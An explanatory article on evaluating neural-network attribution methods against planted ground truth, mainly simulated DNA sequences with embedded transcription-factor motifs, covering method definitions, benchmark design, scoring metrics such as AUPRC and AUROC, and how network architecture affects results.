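# Testing attribution methods on planted ground truth: embedded DNA motifs, compiled transformers and planted circuits

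## What attribution methods claim and why researchers plant the answer

An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one of its outputs, and scores each part of the input, or each part of the network, for its contribution to that output. The scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture for an image classifier, and as a row of letters, one per base, with heights that show the scores for a network that takes DNA as input. Biologists use these scores to look for stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and researchers who study language models use them to find the words or internal parts that led to an answer.

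The scores are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a network trained on ordinary data uses to reach its outputs. Some researchers therefore plant the answer. They insert known patterns into artificial DNA or known trigger words into training text, and some go further and build a network whose inner workings they chose. They then test whether an attribution method recovers what they planted.

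### Networks that read DNA and networks that read text

Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. The regulatory function of a stretch of DNA depends on its combination of motifs, including their spacing and orientation (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024, *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*). A sequence-to-function network takes the DNA letters as input and predicts what a laboratory experiment would measure there, such as whether a certain protein binds. The input represents each base as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three.

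These networks can be very large. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) describe a network that takes a million bases and predicts 5,930 series of measurements along the human genome. Attribution methods can be tested on much smaller tasks. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used artificial sequences of 200 bases and three yes-or-no labels.

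A motif is rarely one fixed sequence. The protein GATA1, for instance, binds to both GATAA and GATTA. Biologists therefore describe a motif with a position weight matrix, a table with one row per letter and one column per position. *BLAMM*, a paper on motif-finding software, describes how to build the matrix by lining up known binding sites, counting how often each letter occurs at each position, turning the counts into probabilities, and comparing those with the letter's frequency in background DNA.

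weight of letter b at position j = log₂( p(b, j) / q(b) )

Here p is the letter's probability at that position in the motif and q is its background probability. If A occurs in 80 per cent of the binding sites at some position and in 20 per cent of background DNA, its weight there is log₂ 4 = 2. A letter that occurs in 5 per cent of the sites against the same background gets −2. The weights along a stretch of DNA add up to a match score, which is related to how strongly the protein binds there, according to *Insights gained from a comprehensive all-against-all transcription factor binding motif benchmarking study*. Public databases hold thousands of such motif descriptions. The *JASPAR 2026* release of one such database also includes software that simulates regulatory sequences from its motifs.

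A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons that processes each position separately. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a given task. In one simple circuit, an early head records, at each token's position, which token came before it. A later head uses these records to find the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and predicts that token again.

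### How the methods compute their scores

A very small network helps to show how the methods differ. Shrikumar and colleagues use one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. One can think of the inputs as two copies of a motif, either of which is enough for full activity. With both copies present the output is 1, with neither it is 0, and it seems natural to give each copy half the credit.

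**Occlusion** replaces one input at a time and records the change:

score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) applies the same idea to DNA by changing each base in turn to each of the other three and running the network again after each change. For 200 positions, that takes 600 extra runs. Occlusion is slow, and its results depend strongly on how many features are removed together, as Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. It also fails in the two-input network, where removing either copy leaves the output at 1, so both copies score zero.

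Saturation occurs when the evidence in the input has already pushed the output to its maximum, so changing the input slightly or removing one of several pieces of evidence no longer changes the output.

**The gradient**, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how fast the output changes with a tiny change in xᵢ. A single backward pass yields the gradient for every input, so it takes far less compute than ISM. Its weakness is again saturation, because the function is flat at (1, 1) and both scores are zero.

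**Gradient-times-input**, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, takes the size and sign of the input into account, but the score is still zero whenever the input or the gradient is zero. The score can also jump. For a single unit ReLU(x − 10), it is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output is still close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues found that, as a result, the method gave too much importance to weak motif matches in their DNA simulation.

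Two further methods avoid saturation by explaining the difference between the output on x and the output on a reference input x′, an uninformative input that some papers call a baseline.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

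score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the two-input network with reference (0, 0), the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each copy gets 0.5. Using 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral well enough. The method's weakness is that its scores depend on the reference and on the inputs in between. The input halfway between a DNA sequence and its reference is a blend of letters, not a real DNA sequence, and training does little to constrain how the network behaves on it.

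**DeepLIFT**, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every neuron's activation with its activation on the reference input. If a neuron's activation t differs from its reference value by Δt, the contributions of the neurons that feed into it must sum to Δt. The method divides each contribution by the change in the neuron it came from, which gives a multiplier, and chains the multipliers backward through the network much as one chains derivatives:

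m(x → z) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → z)

For a nonlinear unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, the so-called Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δoutput/Δinput. In the two-input network the argument of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and each copy again gets 0.5. (A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately, for cases where they cancel.)

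DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Its weakness is that the result can depend on how the network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks with the same output for every input:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, with a reference of zero, the Rescale rule assigns the inputs attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only gradients of the overall function. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the Rescale rule as invariant to implementation, which this example contradicts.

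**Grad-CAM** works only on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors, or filters, along the input. The output of one filter at all positions is a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map Aₖ in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the output with respect to it, and add up the weighted maps:

αₖ = average over positions p of ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

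score at p = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p) )

The result is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for a whole image in two widely used networks, and the final ReLU discards evidence against the output. This coarseness is a serious problem for DNA, where a single base can determine whether a protein binds.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both measure attributions relative to a reference input, so changing the reference can change the heatmap for the same prediction, even when both heatmaps are calculated correctly. For photographs, the reference is often a black image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual text but works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues use either the background frequency of each letter at every position or shuffled copies of the sequence. *MORC3 represses a tandem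 repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, a study of a stretch of regulatory DNA, compares each sequence with 20 shuffled copies that keep the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of letters but break up the motifs.

### Why a wrong-looking heatmap is ambiguous

Suppose a heatmap for a DNA network highlights a stretch of random-looking letters but not a well-known motif. We can't tell from the heatmap whether the network relies on that stretch, perhaps because of a quirk in its training data, or relies on the motif and the attribution method put the scores in the wrong place.

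Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of showed whether a strange attribution came from the network or from the attribution method. A popular test alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's output falls. But the altered image may be unlike anything in training, and the output could fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the score lies inside a box a person has drawn around the object. This assumes the network uses the object. In one of their pictures, of a butterfly on a leaf, part of the score was on the leaf, which may be an error of the method or may be correct, since a leaf is good evidence that a butterfly is present.

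Both kinds of fault occur in practice. The same paper applies integrated gradients to a network that predicts properties of molecules, where several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The fault was in the network's design, which did not mix information between atoms and their neighbours properly, so the network could not tell those atoms apart. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026), a paper on software for DNA networks, describes faults in the attribution software instead. Common implementations of DeepLIFT/SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, look up each of the network's operations in an internal list of nonlinear ones. If a nonlinear operation is missing from the list, or the network uses the same one twice, the software can return wrong scores without any warning. The only sign is that the scores no longer sum to the difference between the two outputs. Checking the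 sum is worthwhile, but scores can add up to the right total and still be assigned to the wrong bases.

Comparing several methods does not show whether an attribution is correct either. In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) took a network that detects where the translation of a gene into protein begins, and collected 18,682 single-letter changes to real human sequences that flipped its prediction. They checked whether each method gave its highest score to the changed position. The best of seven methods did so for 45.1 per cent of the changes and the worst for 7.0 per cent. Methods can disagree even on networks small enough to write by hand, partly because, as Sarpong and Commey stress, they measure different quantities.

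Sundararajan and colleagues responded by setting out properties that any good method should have and deriving a method that has them. Their proof rules out certain errors, but it doesn't establish whether the scores on a particular network match what that network uses. To check that, researchers need a case where they already know the answer.

### Two meanings of "the known answer"

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two things an experimenter might know. The first, here called data-level ground truth, is which features determine the label in the process that generated the data. The second, here called model-level ground truth, is which features influence the trained network's prediction, even if the network has learned the wrong relationship.

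Planting motifs in artificial DNA gives data-level ground truth directly. An experimenter who chooses where to insert GATA1 and TAL1 motifs, and labels a sequence positive whenever it contains both, knows exactly which positions determine the label. This doesn't establish which positions the network uses. The network might recognise only four of a motif's six letters, because four are enough to predict the label. A faithful attribution method would then assign little or no importance to the other two, and a test against the data-level truth would count this as a mistake.

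Errors in the other direction are also possible. In one of Shrikumar and colleagues' simulated sequences, the letters CAGTTG appeared by chance, one letter different from the TAL1 pattern CAGATG. Data-level truth counts them as background because nobody planted them, but a network that has learned to detect TAL1 may well respond to them a little, and the planted positions alone do not show how much.

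A network that ignored the motifs altogether could hardly predict the labels, so high accuracy on new sequences narrows this gap, but it does not close it. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, a review of work on plant DNA, notes that attributions can vary between training runs even when accuracy is similar. The data-level truth is identical for all those runs, so any real difference in what the networks use will look like an error of the method.

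Miró-Nicolau and colleagues aim for model-level truth, and they obtain it by intervention. They divide an artificial input into parts, remove one part S, and define its true importance as

g(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

Removing part of a natural input leaves a hole that has to be filled, and the filling may itself distort the network's output. With artificial data, the experimenter can avoid this by generating the same input without the part, such as a bird without its wings.

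However, this formula is the occlusion formula from above. Applied to the two-input network at saturation, it gives both copies of the motif a "true" importance of zero, so integrated gradients would be penalized for splitting the importance evenly between them. Model-level truth still depends on a definition of importance, and some cases have more than one defensible answer. Researchers can establish model-level truth more directly by controlling the network itself, either computing its weights from a known program or training it under constraints that force a chosen mechanism.

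### Scores for input positions and scores for internal components

The methods described so far score parts of the input, such as bases or tokens. A second family scores parts of the network: neurons, attention heads, layers or whole circuits. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two families developed in separate communities but use largely the same techniques.

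The component version of occlusion is activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, for example a sentence with a key name replaced. In a third run, on the corrupted input again, the researcher restores a single component to the activation it had on the clean input. The more of the original output this brings back, the higher the component's score. A large transformer has a great many components, and one run for each is expensive. Attribution patching therefore approximates the result with gradients:

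score of component c ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the output with respect to c on the corrupted run

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It applies gradient-times-input inside the network, with the corrupted run as the reference. Like gradient-times-input, it can fail where the output is locally flat, because the gradient there is zero however much the component matters.

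The two families need different planted answers. Tests with embedded motifs or planted words in text score attributions to input positions. Two networks that compute the same function should receive the same input attributions, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues count DeepLIFT's differing results on f and g as a defect. A method that scores components should distinguish f from g, because one network subtracts 1 after its first ReLU and the other before it. Even someone who knows the whole function from inputs to outputs cannot tell which of the two mechanisms is present, so circuit tests need a network whose mechanism the experimenter fixed in advance.

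## Building and scoring a DNA test with embedded motifs

To run a test with embedded motifs, the experimenter needs to control the training data but not the network's internal mechanism. The experimenter generates artificial DNA, inserts motifs and records their positions, labels each sequence by a rule about those motifs, and trains a network to predict the labels. An attribution method then scores every base in sequences the network has not seen, and the experimenter compares these scores with the recorded positions. Some of the choices made at each step can make the method's final score much less informative than it seems.

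### Writing the sequences

The simplest background draws each letter independently. Shrikumar and colleagues drew A, C, G and T with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, close to their shares in the human genome. Such a background contains binding sites only by chance, so the record of planted motifs is nearly complete except for short patterns, which often appear by accident. With these probabilities, GATA starts at any given position with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0054. A sequence of 200 bases has 197 possible starting positions, so GATA appears by chance about once per sequence. The longer CAGATG appears in about one sequence in 24.

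The experimenter can also shuffle real DNA or sample from a statistical model fitted to it, which keeps some of the composition of real sequences but breaks up most of their motifs. Unshuffled genomic DNA is more realistic, but it contains unrecorded binding sites, and a method would lose points for correctly highlighting them. Ferenc, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *inMOTIFin*, scored the realism of several kinds of background using software that includes a DNA language model. Sequences of independently drawn letters with a high share of G and C scored best, ahead of sequences sampled from a model fitted to real DNA. This order is surprising, and the score may mainly reflect overall composition.

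The experimenter then creates each motif instance, either by sampling each letter from the motif's probability table or by inserting the same string every time, usually the strongest match. If a motif has six positions and the preferred letter at each has probability 0.8, only about 26 per cent (0.8⁶) of sampled instances will match the preferred string exactly. Sampling imitates the variety of real binding sites and lets the experimenter check whether stronger matches receive higher scores. But some sampled instances are too weak for any network to tell from background, and they are still recorded as motif positions. Using a fixed string avoids this problem but tests only the easy case.

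Some tests still use fixed strings as motifs. *mLS-GKM* (2026), which describes a classifier that compares sequences by their short gapped patterns, generated 15,000 sequences of 500 bases for each of three motifs and inserted one to three copies of GTAAACA, GGGGAGGGG or CTTATCG. An attribution method followed by a program that groups high-scoring stretches recovered all three. Inserting a motif can also change a sequence's base composition, which a classifier could use without recognising the motif. A 500-base background with 20 per cent G contains about 100 Gs, give or take 9, and three copies of GGGGAGGGG add about 19 more, so a classifier could get some way by counting Gs.

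Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, propose a simple check for this. They shuffle the positive sequences in a way that preserves the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs but destroys the motifs, then rerun the classifier. If the shuffled sequences score as high as the originals, the task does not require the motif, so there is no reason to expect an attribution method to find it.

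If every motif sits near the middle of its sequence, a method that merely favours central positions will score well. Han and Kim measured this effect on real binding sites in windows of 512 bases. For the 19-base motif of the protein CTCF, a guess placed uniformly at random covers 3.8 per cent of the motif on average, and a guess that follows the motif's usual positions covers 7.0 per cent. Inserting motifs at uniformly random positions removes this advantage.

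### Choosing the rule and the decoys

The label can depend on one motif, on a combination, on a count, or on the order and spacing of several motifs. If it depends on two motifs appearing together, the negative sequences have to include some with each motif alone. Otherwise, a network can reach perfect accuracy by detecting just one of the two, and an attribution method that gives the other a score of zero would be right.

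Many designs also insert decoys, which are real motifs that are unrelated to the label. Without decoys, a network only has to distinguish motifs from random letters, and an attribution method that highlights anything motif-like gets a perfect score. A decoy must appear equally often, on average, in positive and negative sequences, since otherwise it predicts the label and the network may learn to use it.

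### Training and attribution

The experimenter splits the sequences, typically into 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for testing, and measures accuracy on the test set. If accuracy is low, the test ends, because a network that has not learned the rule cannot be expected to use the motifs. But high accuracy does not prove that the network uses them. Han and Kim trained networks on real binding sites and found high accuracy for all five proteins they studied in detail, including two whose motifs the attributions did not recover. For one of these two, TBP, the network gave uniformly random DNA an average output of 0.983, against 0.745 for real binding sites, so it was not using the TBP motif in the way a biologist would hope.

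The tester must also choose which output to explain. A yes-or-no classifier usually ends in a sigmoid, which converts a number called the logit into a value between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂, with a reference of zero for both inputs, so that the reference output is 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is practically 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5, the whole increase. If both inputs are 100, the output is still practically 1, but x₁ gets a score of only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled. Scoring contributions to the logit avoids this distortion, which would affect comparisons between sequences with different numbers of motifs.

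Attribution methods return up to four numbers per position, one for each letter, but scoring needs one per position. The usual solution is to multiply the numbers by the one-hot input, which keeps only the number for the letter present. If a method uses a reference input, that input should match the background. Letter frequencies are therefore a suitable reference when the background letters are drawn independently.

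### The designs of 2016 to 2018

In *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the forerunner of the DeepLIFT paper, a 200-base sequence was positive if it contained both GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores, but gradient-based methods missed GATA.

A year later, Shrikumar and colleagues replaced the fixed strings with instances sampled from the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs, inserting up to three of each at random, non-overlapping positions. The sequences were divided equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. A single small convolutional network predicted whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was and whether TAL1 was, so each motif also served as a decoy when testing attributions for the other's label.

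In each test sequence, they took the five best matches to each motif, planted or accidental, and plotted each match's importance against its strength instead of giving each method a single overall score. A good method should give TAL1 high scores for the TAL1 label and low scores for the GATA1 label, and should score stronger matches higher. For the joint label, it should give both motifs high scores, and higher ones when both are present.

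Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed two of these tests when multiplied by the input. It assigned TAL1 positive importance for the GATA1 label, and for the joint label it did not assign motifs higher importance when both were present. With both gradient-times-input and guided backpropagation, importance jumped suddenly at a log-odds match score of about 7 and varied little among stronger matches. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes missed TAL1 for the joint label.

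A network that requires both motifs may compute something like the smaller of two signals, and this accounts for the last failure. Take min(i₁, i₂) with i₁ = 3, i₂ = 2 and a reference of zero. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, i₂ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit:

integrated gradients: i₁ gets 0, i₂ gets 2

RevealCancel: i₁ gets 1, i₂ gets 1

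The zero for i₁ follows from the definition of the method, but it would mislead a biologist, because removing the first motif would reduce the output to 0. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule splits the credit evenly, as Shapley values do in this case. In the simulation, using RevealCancel on the final layer recovered the missed TAL1 motifs. Using it on the convolutional layers as well added noise, probably because it passed importance back to motif detectors that had not fired.

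Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, planted a rule that depended on two motifs together, to test whether a method could detect the interaction. They generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 bases, with 46 per cent G and C, in three equal sets. They inserted one or two copies of the ELF1 motif into each sequence in the first set, SIX5 in the second, and one or two copies of each motif in the third. Only the third set counted as positive. As decoys, they inserted AP1 and TAL1 motifs into random subsets of all three sets, with at most one copy of each per sequence. Every inserted instance was the strongest match to its motif.

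A network with one convolutional and one dense layer reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out sequences, so it must have used both the ELF1 and SIX5 motifs. A network that could not detect ELF1 would be unable to distinguish the second set from the third, and would misclassify about a third of all sequences. One that could not detect SIX5 would misclassify about as many.

Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, replaces one motif with background frequencies and recomputes the importance scores:

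interaction of B with A = importance of B in the original sequence − importance of B after replacing A

If the network needs both motifs, removing ELF1 should make SIX5 less important. With both DeepLIFT and plain gradients, ELF1 and SIX5 were the only pair among the four motifs to score high. The decoys show that the method does not give high scores to just any two motifs in the same sequence. But this test was about as favourable as one could design, because it used strongest-match motifs and a network with perfect accuracy.

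### Simulation software

These early tests used custom simulations. *seqgra* (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022) combined simulation, training and evaluation in one package. A definition file specifies the background and the rules, which range from a fixed string at the centre of the sequence to combinations of motifs in which only the order or spacing differs between classes. The simulator marks each position as "grammar" if a rule changed it and as "background" otherwise. The network trains only on sequences and labels, and the package then compares the marks with the output of eight attribution methods. One of the eight, sufficient input subsets, returns a yes or no for each position instead of a score. It searches for a set of positions that keeps the prediction above a threshold when all other positions are masked.

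inMOTIFin, which comes from Ferenc and colleagues, concentrates on the simulation. A first version appeared in June 2025 and the published one in January 2026. It's also the simulator on the JASPAR website. The user sets the number of motif instances per sequence, their positions and their orientation, either as fixed values or as distributions to sample from. Motifs can belong to groups whose members tend to occur together, which gives a looser rule than a fixed pair, or they can have fixed distances between them. The first version generated its backgrounds from letter frequencies; the published one can also shuffle real sequences or fit a hidden Markov model to them. Both versions can mask or move binding sites in real DNA.

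For scoring, the most useful part of the package is its output file, which gives the exact position of every insertion and, in the published version, the probabilities used to draw each letter. Ferenc and colleagues also show that a planted motif can be too weak to find. With one motif-discovery program, the limit was a length of six bases and an average information content of 1.4 bits per position, on a scale where 0 means random and 2 means a single fixed letter. In their neural network examples, they insert GATA and TAL motifs into backgrounds and record the change in output, but they do not compare attribution methods.

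Other recent work includes the simulation in a larger toolkit. *DeepGeSeq*, a library for training DNA networks, checks its training code on random sequences containing CTCF, TP53, SRF and CEBPB motifs. *BaGGLS*, a statistical method for finding interactions, uses a harder rule based on the two halves of the REST motif appearing in a specific order and spacing. Its training set has 35,000 sequences of 500 bases. A motif scanner locates matches to any of 755 known motifs, and *BaGGLS* then applies its own statistical analysis to the attribution scores. An error in the final result could therefore come from the network, the attribution method, the scanner or the statistical analysis.

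### Scoring the positions

Scoring starts with a decision about which positions count as motif. Counting every inserted base is simple, but some columns of a motif are nearly random. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, used the information content of the distribution from which each letter came:

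I = 2 + Σ p(b) log₂ p(b), summed over the four letters b

They count a position as motif if I is greater than zero. This works because their background gives all four letters equal probability, which makes I exactly zero at background positions. With the 0.3/0.2/0.2/0.3 background, I would be about 0.03 at those positions and the whole sequence would count as motif, so the threshold has to be higher than the background's value of I. Even with equal probabilities, a motif column that is almost random counts as much as one that always holds the same letter. If the network ignores the almost random column, a method that faithfully shows this loses points.

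The experimenter then ranks the positions by score. Suppose a sequence has ten positions, three of which belong to a motif, and the top of the ranking looks like this:

| Rank | Position belongs to | Share of motif bases found so far (recall) | Share of selected bases that are motif (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | motif | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| 2 | motif | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 3 | background | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | motif | 3/3 | 3/4 |

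The remaining six positions are all background. The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC, adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall. *GECSI*, a paper on predicting the state of chromatin from gene expression, writes this stepwise version as

AUPRC = Σ (recallᵢ − recallᵢ₋₁) × precisionᵢ

Recall rises by one third at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so the result is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.917. This stepwise sum is also called average precision.

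AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif base ranks above a randomly chosen background base. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, because the background base in third place ranks above the last motif base. AUROC is therefore 20/21, or 0.952.

The two measures look similar here, but their chance levels differ. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the length of the motif. The chance level of AUPRC is the share of positions that belong to the motif, which is 0.3 in the example and 0.04 for 8 motif bases in a sequence of 200. (For a single sequence, the average over all random orderings is higher, about 0.064, because a motif base ranked near the top by luck raises the score a lot.) The same effect appears in ordinary prediction tasks. In *Modeling strategies for in vivo transcription factor binding predictions*, about 2 per cent of the test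 regions are positive, so the best model's AUPRC of 0.457 is roughly 20 times the chance level of 0.02.

AUROC can be high despite serious errors when the motif is short. In the sequence with 8 motif bases in 200, a method might rank eight background bases first and the eight motif bases directly after them. Its top eight bases would all be wrong, but AUROC would still be 0.958, since each motif base ranks above 184 of the 192 background bases. AUPRC would be only 0.34. AUPRC is more informative for finding motifs, as long as its chance level is reported next to it.

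Overlap scores need the same care. Han and Kim take the window with the highest total attribution, as long as the motif itself, and measure how much of the motif it covers. For a motif of length L in a sequence of length N, the chance level is L/(N − L + 1). In 512 bases this is 0.020 for the 10-base motif of the protein MAX and 0.038 for the 19-base motif of CTCF. They correct a raw score s for its chance level π with

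adjusted score = (s − π)/(1 − π)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. The correction matters most for low scores. Using a chance level that allows for the motifs' usual positions, they find that CTCF goes from 0.586 to 0.555, which changes little, while TBP goes from 0.013 to −0.042. A raw score of 0.013 might pass for weak recovery, but it is no better than guessing.

Rankings also discard information. Many comparisons rank positions by absolute score, which ignores the sign. A method that gives the three motif bases −0.9, −0.8 and −0.4 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, although the first heatmap shows the motif lowering the output and the second shows it raising the output. Ranking by signed score keeps the sign but puts bases that really do lower the output at the bottom of the list. Both rankings ignore how far apart the scores are. If the motif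 bases score 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 and all background bases score 0.49, AUROC and AUPRC are both perfect, but nobody would notice the motif in the heatmap.

Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021) therefore add a signal-to-noise ratio in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*. It divides the average score at motif positions by the average of the 20 highest scores elsewhere in the sequence, so it is low when a few background bases score as high as the motif.

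### The choice of network

Koo and Ploenzke showed how much an attribution method's score can depend on the network it is applied to. They generated 20,000 sequences of 200 bases. Positive sequences contained three to five core motifs, drawn from those of five proteins (CEBPB, GABPA, MAX, SP1 and YY1), in either orientation. For negative sequences they added 100 other motifs to the pool, so that a negative could contain one or two core motifs but would rarely contain three. They trained a shallow network with two hidden layers and a deep one with five, varied the activation function of the first layer, and trained each combination ten times.

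An activation function determines how a neuron's output depends on its total input. ReLU is the usual choice, but Koo and Ploenzke also tried several others, including the exponential function, in the first layer only. They reasoned that an exponential amplifies strong inputs so much that any background noise that gets through will swamp the later layers. To reach good accuracy, the network therefore has to learn first-layer filters that respond to motifs and very little else.

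Accuracy on new sequences was a poor predictor of the quality of the attribution maps. The deep network with sigmoid activations classified sequences well compared with the shallow one, but its maps scored clearly lower on both AUROC and AUPRC. The exponential activation gave the best maps in both networks and improved them for all four attribution methods tested. In silico mutagenesis was the most reliable of the four, followed by DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT. For most activation functions, the two measures ranked the networks differently, with the shallow network slightly higher on AUROC and the deep one slightly higher on AUPRC.

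A related experiment by Koo and Ploenzke, with 12 motifs and one label for each, helps to explain the result. They compared the first-layer filters of a deep network with the planted motifs. With exponential activations, about 95 per cent of the filters matched a planted motif. With most other activation functions, the filters had no significant matches, even though accuracy was about the same. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, had already found that a network able to assemble motifs in its later layers tends to learn only fragments of them in its first layer. Ghotra and colleagues repeated the attribution test on networks that add attention layers to convolutional ones. The design of the convolutional part affected the quality of the attribution maps more than the choice of attention layers did.

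A low score can mean that the network uses the motifs in a messy way, or that the method describes the network badly. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, separated out one part of the second kind. The four input numbers at each position always sum to 1, so training puts no constraint on what the network does when all four rise together. The gradient still includes that direction. Their correction subtracts the average of the four gradients at each position:

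corrected gradient for letter b = gradient for b − average gradient over the four letters

If the gradients for A, C, G and T are 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the sequence has an A, gradient-times-input gives a score of 5. The correction subtracts the mean gradient, 4, which leaves a score of 1. This is much closer to the effect of a mutation, since changing A to C lowers the output by only about 1. Majdandzic and colleagues trained four networks 50 times each on the data from Koo and Ploenzke, and the correction consistently improved the attribution maps. It didn't change the networks, so the error it removed came from the gradients.

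In silico mutagenesis does not need this correction because it runs the network only on real sequences of letters. But Koo and Ploenzke found that it can also give poor maps on networks with high accuracy. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to what the networks learned, although saturation could also contribute.

A single network is therefore a weak basis for comparing attribution methods, however accurate it is. The gap between two methods may be large on a network with noisy gradients and almost vanish on one with clean motif filters. Picking the network with the best maps favours the conditions under which gradient methods do well, and the networks that biologists use may not meet those conditions. It is more informative to train several architectures of similar accuracy, each several times from different random starting weights, then run every method on all of them and report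 the results for each architecture separately. If one method scores best on every architecture, the choice of network is unlikely to be the reason.

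## How the complexity of the simulated sequences changes the ranking of methods

Even if a method ranks first on every architecture, its rank may depend on the simulated sequences. In most of the tests above, a few motifs sit at random positions in random DNA, and a network can predict the label from which motifs are present. In real regulatory DNA, motifs tend to occur in particular combinations, and many lie near the centre of the regulatory region. *Learning In-Silico Maps of Transcription Factor Binding and Cooperativity interactions*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that networks trained on real DNA often predict protein binding from a broad set of motifs that tend to occur together.

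In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2022), Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje built simulated sequences that keep these combinations and positions. A method that had done well on simpler data did badly on these sequences.

### Building sequences from real regulatory DNA

Most of the DNA in a cell is tightly packed. The stretches that are open to proteins, called accessible regions, differ between cell types. Prakash and colleagues took regions accessible in one cell type as positives and regions accessible only in other cell types as negatives, and did this for five human cell types. Each sequence covers 400 bases around the peak of the accessibility signal. They then turned the real sequences into simulated ones in five steps:

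1. A motif-discovery program searches the positives for patterns that are more common there than in the negatives.
2. A motif scanner locates instances of these patterns in both sets. A motif stays in the simulation only if it has at least 1,000 instances in the positives and is clearly enriched there.
3. The experimenters shuffle each positive sequence, preserving the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs, and put the motif instances back at their original positions, letter for letter.
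4. For each negative, they shuffle a randomly chosen positive to get a background, and insert the negative's own motif instances at their original positions.
5. They run the scanner again, to record any motif instances that the shuffling created by accident.

The enrichment measure in the second step weights each instance by 1/d², where d is its distance from the centre, so an instance 10 bases away counts 100 times as much as one 100 bases away. The total weight per sequence must be at least 1.25 times as high in the positives as in the negatives.

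Shuffling destroys any motifs that the discovery program missed, which leaves few unrecorded binding sites in the background. The positives and negatives both get their backgrounds from shuffled positives, so a network can't separate them by the background's GC content. The negatives also contain the same motifs as the positives, so the network has to learn which combinations and positions of motifs are typical of the positives.

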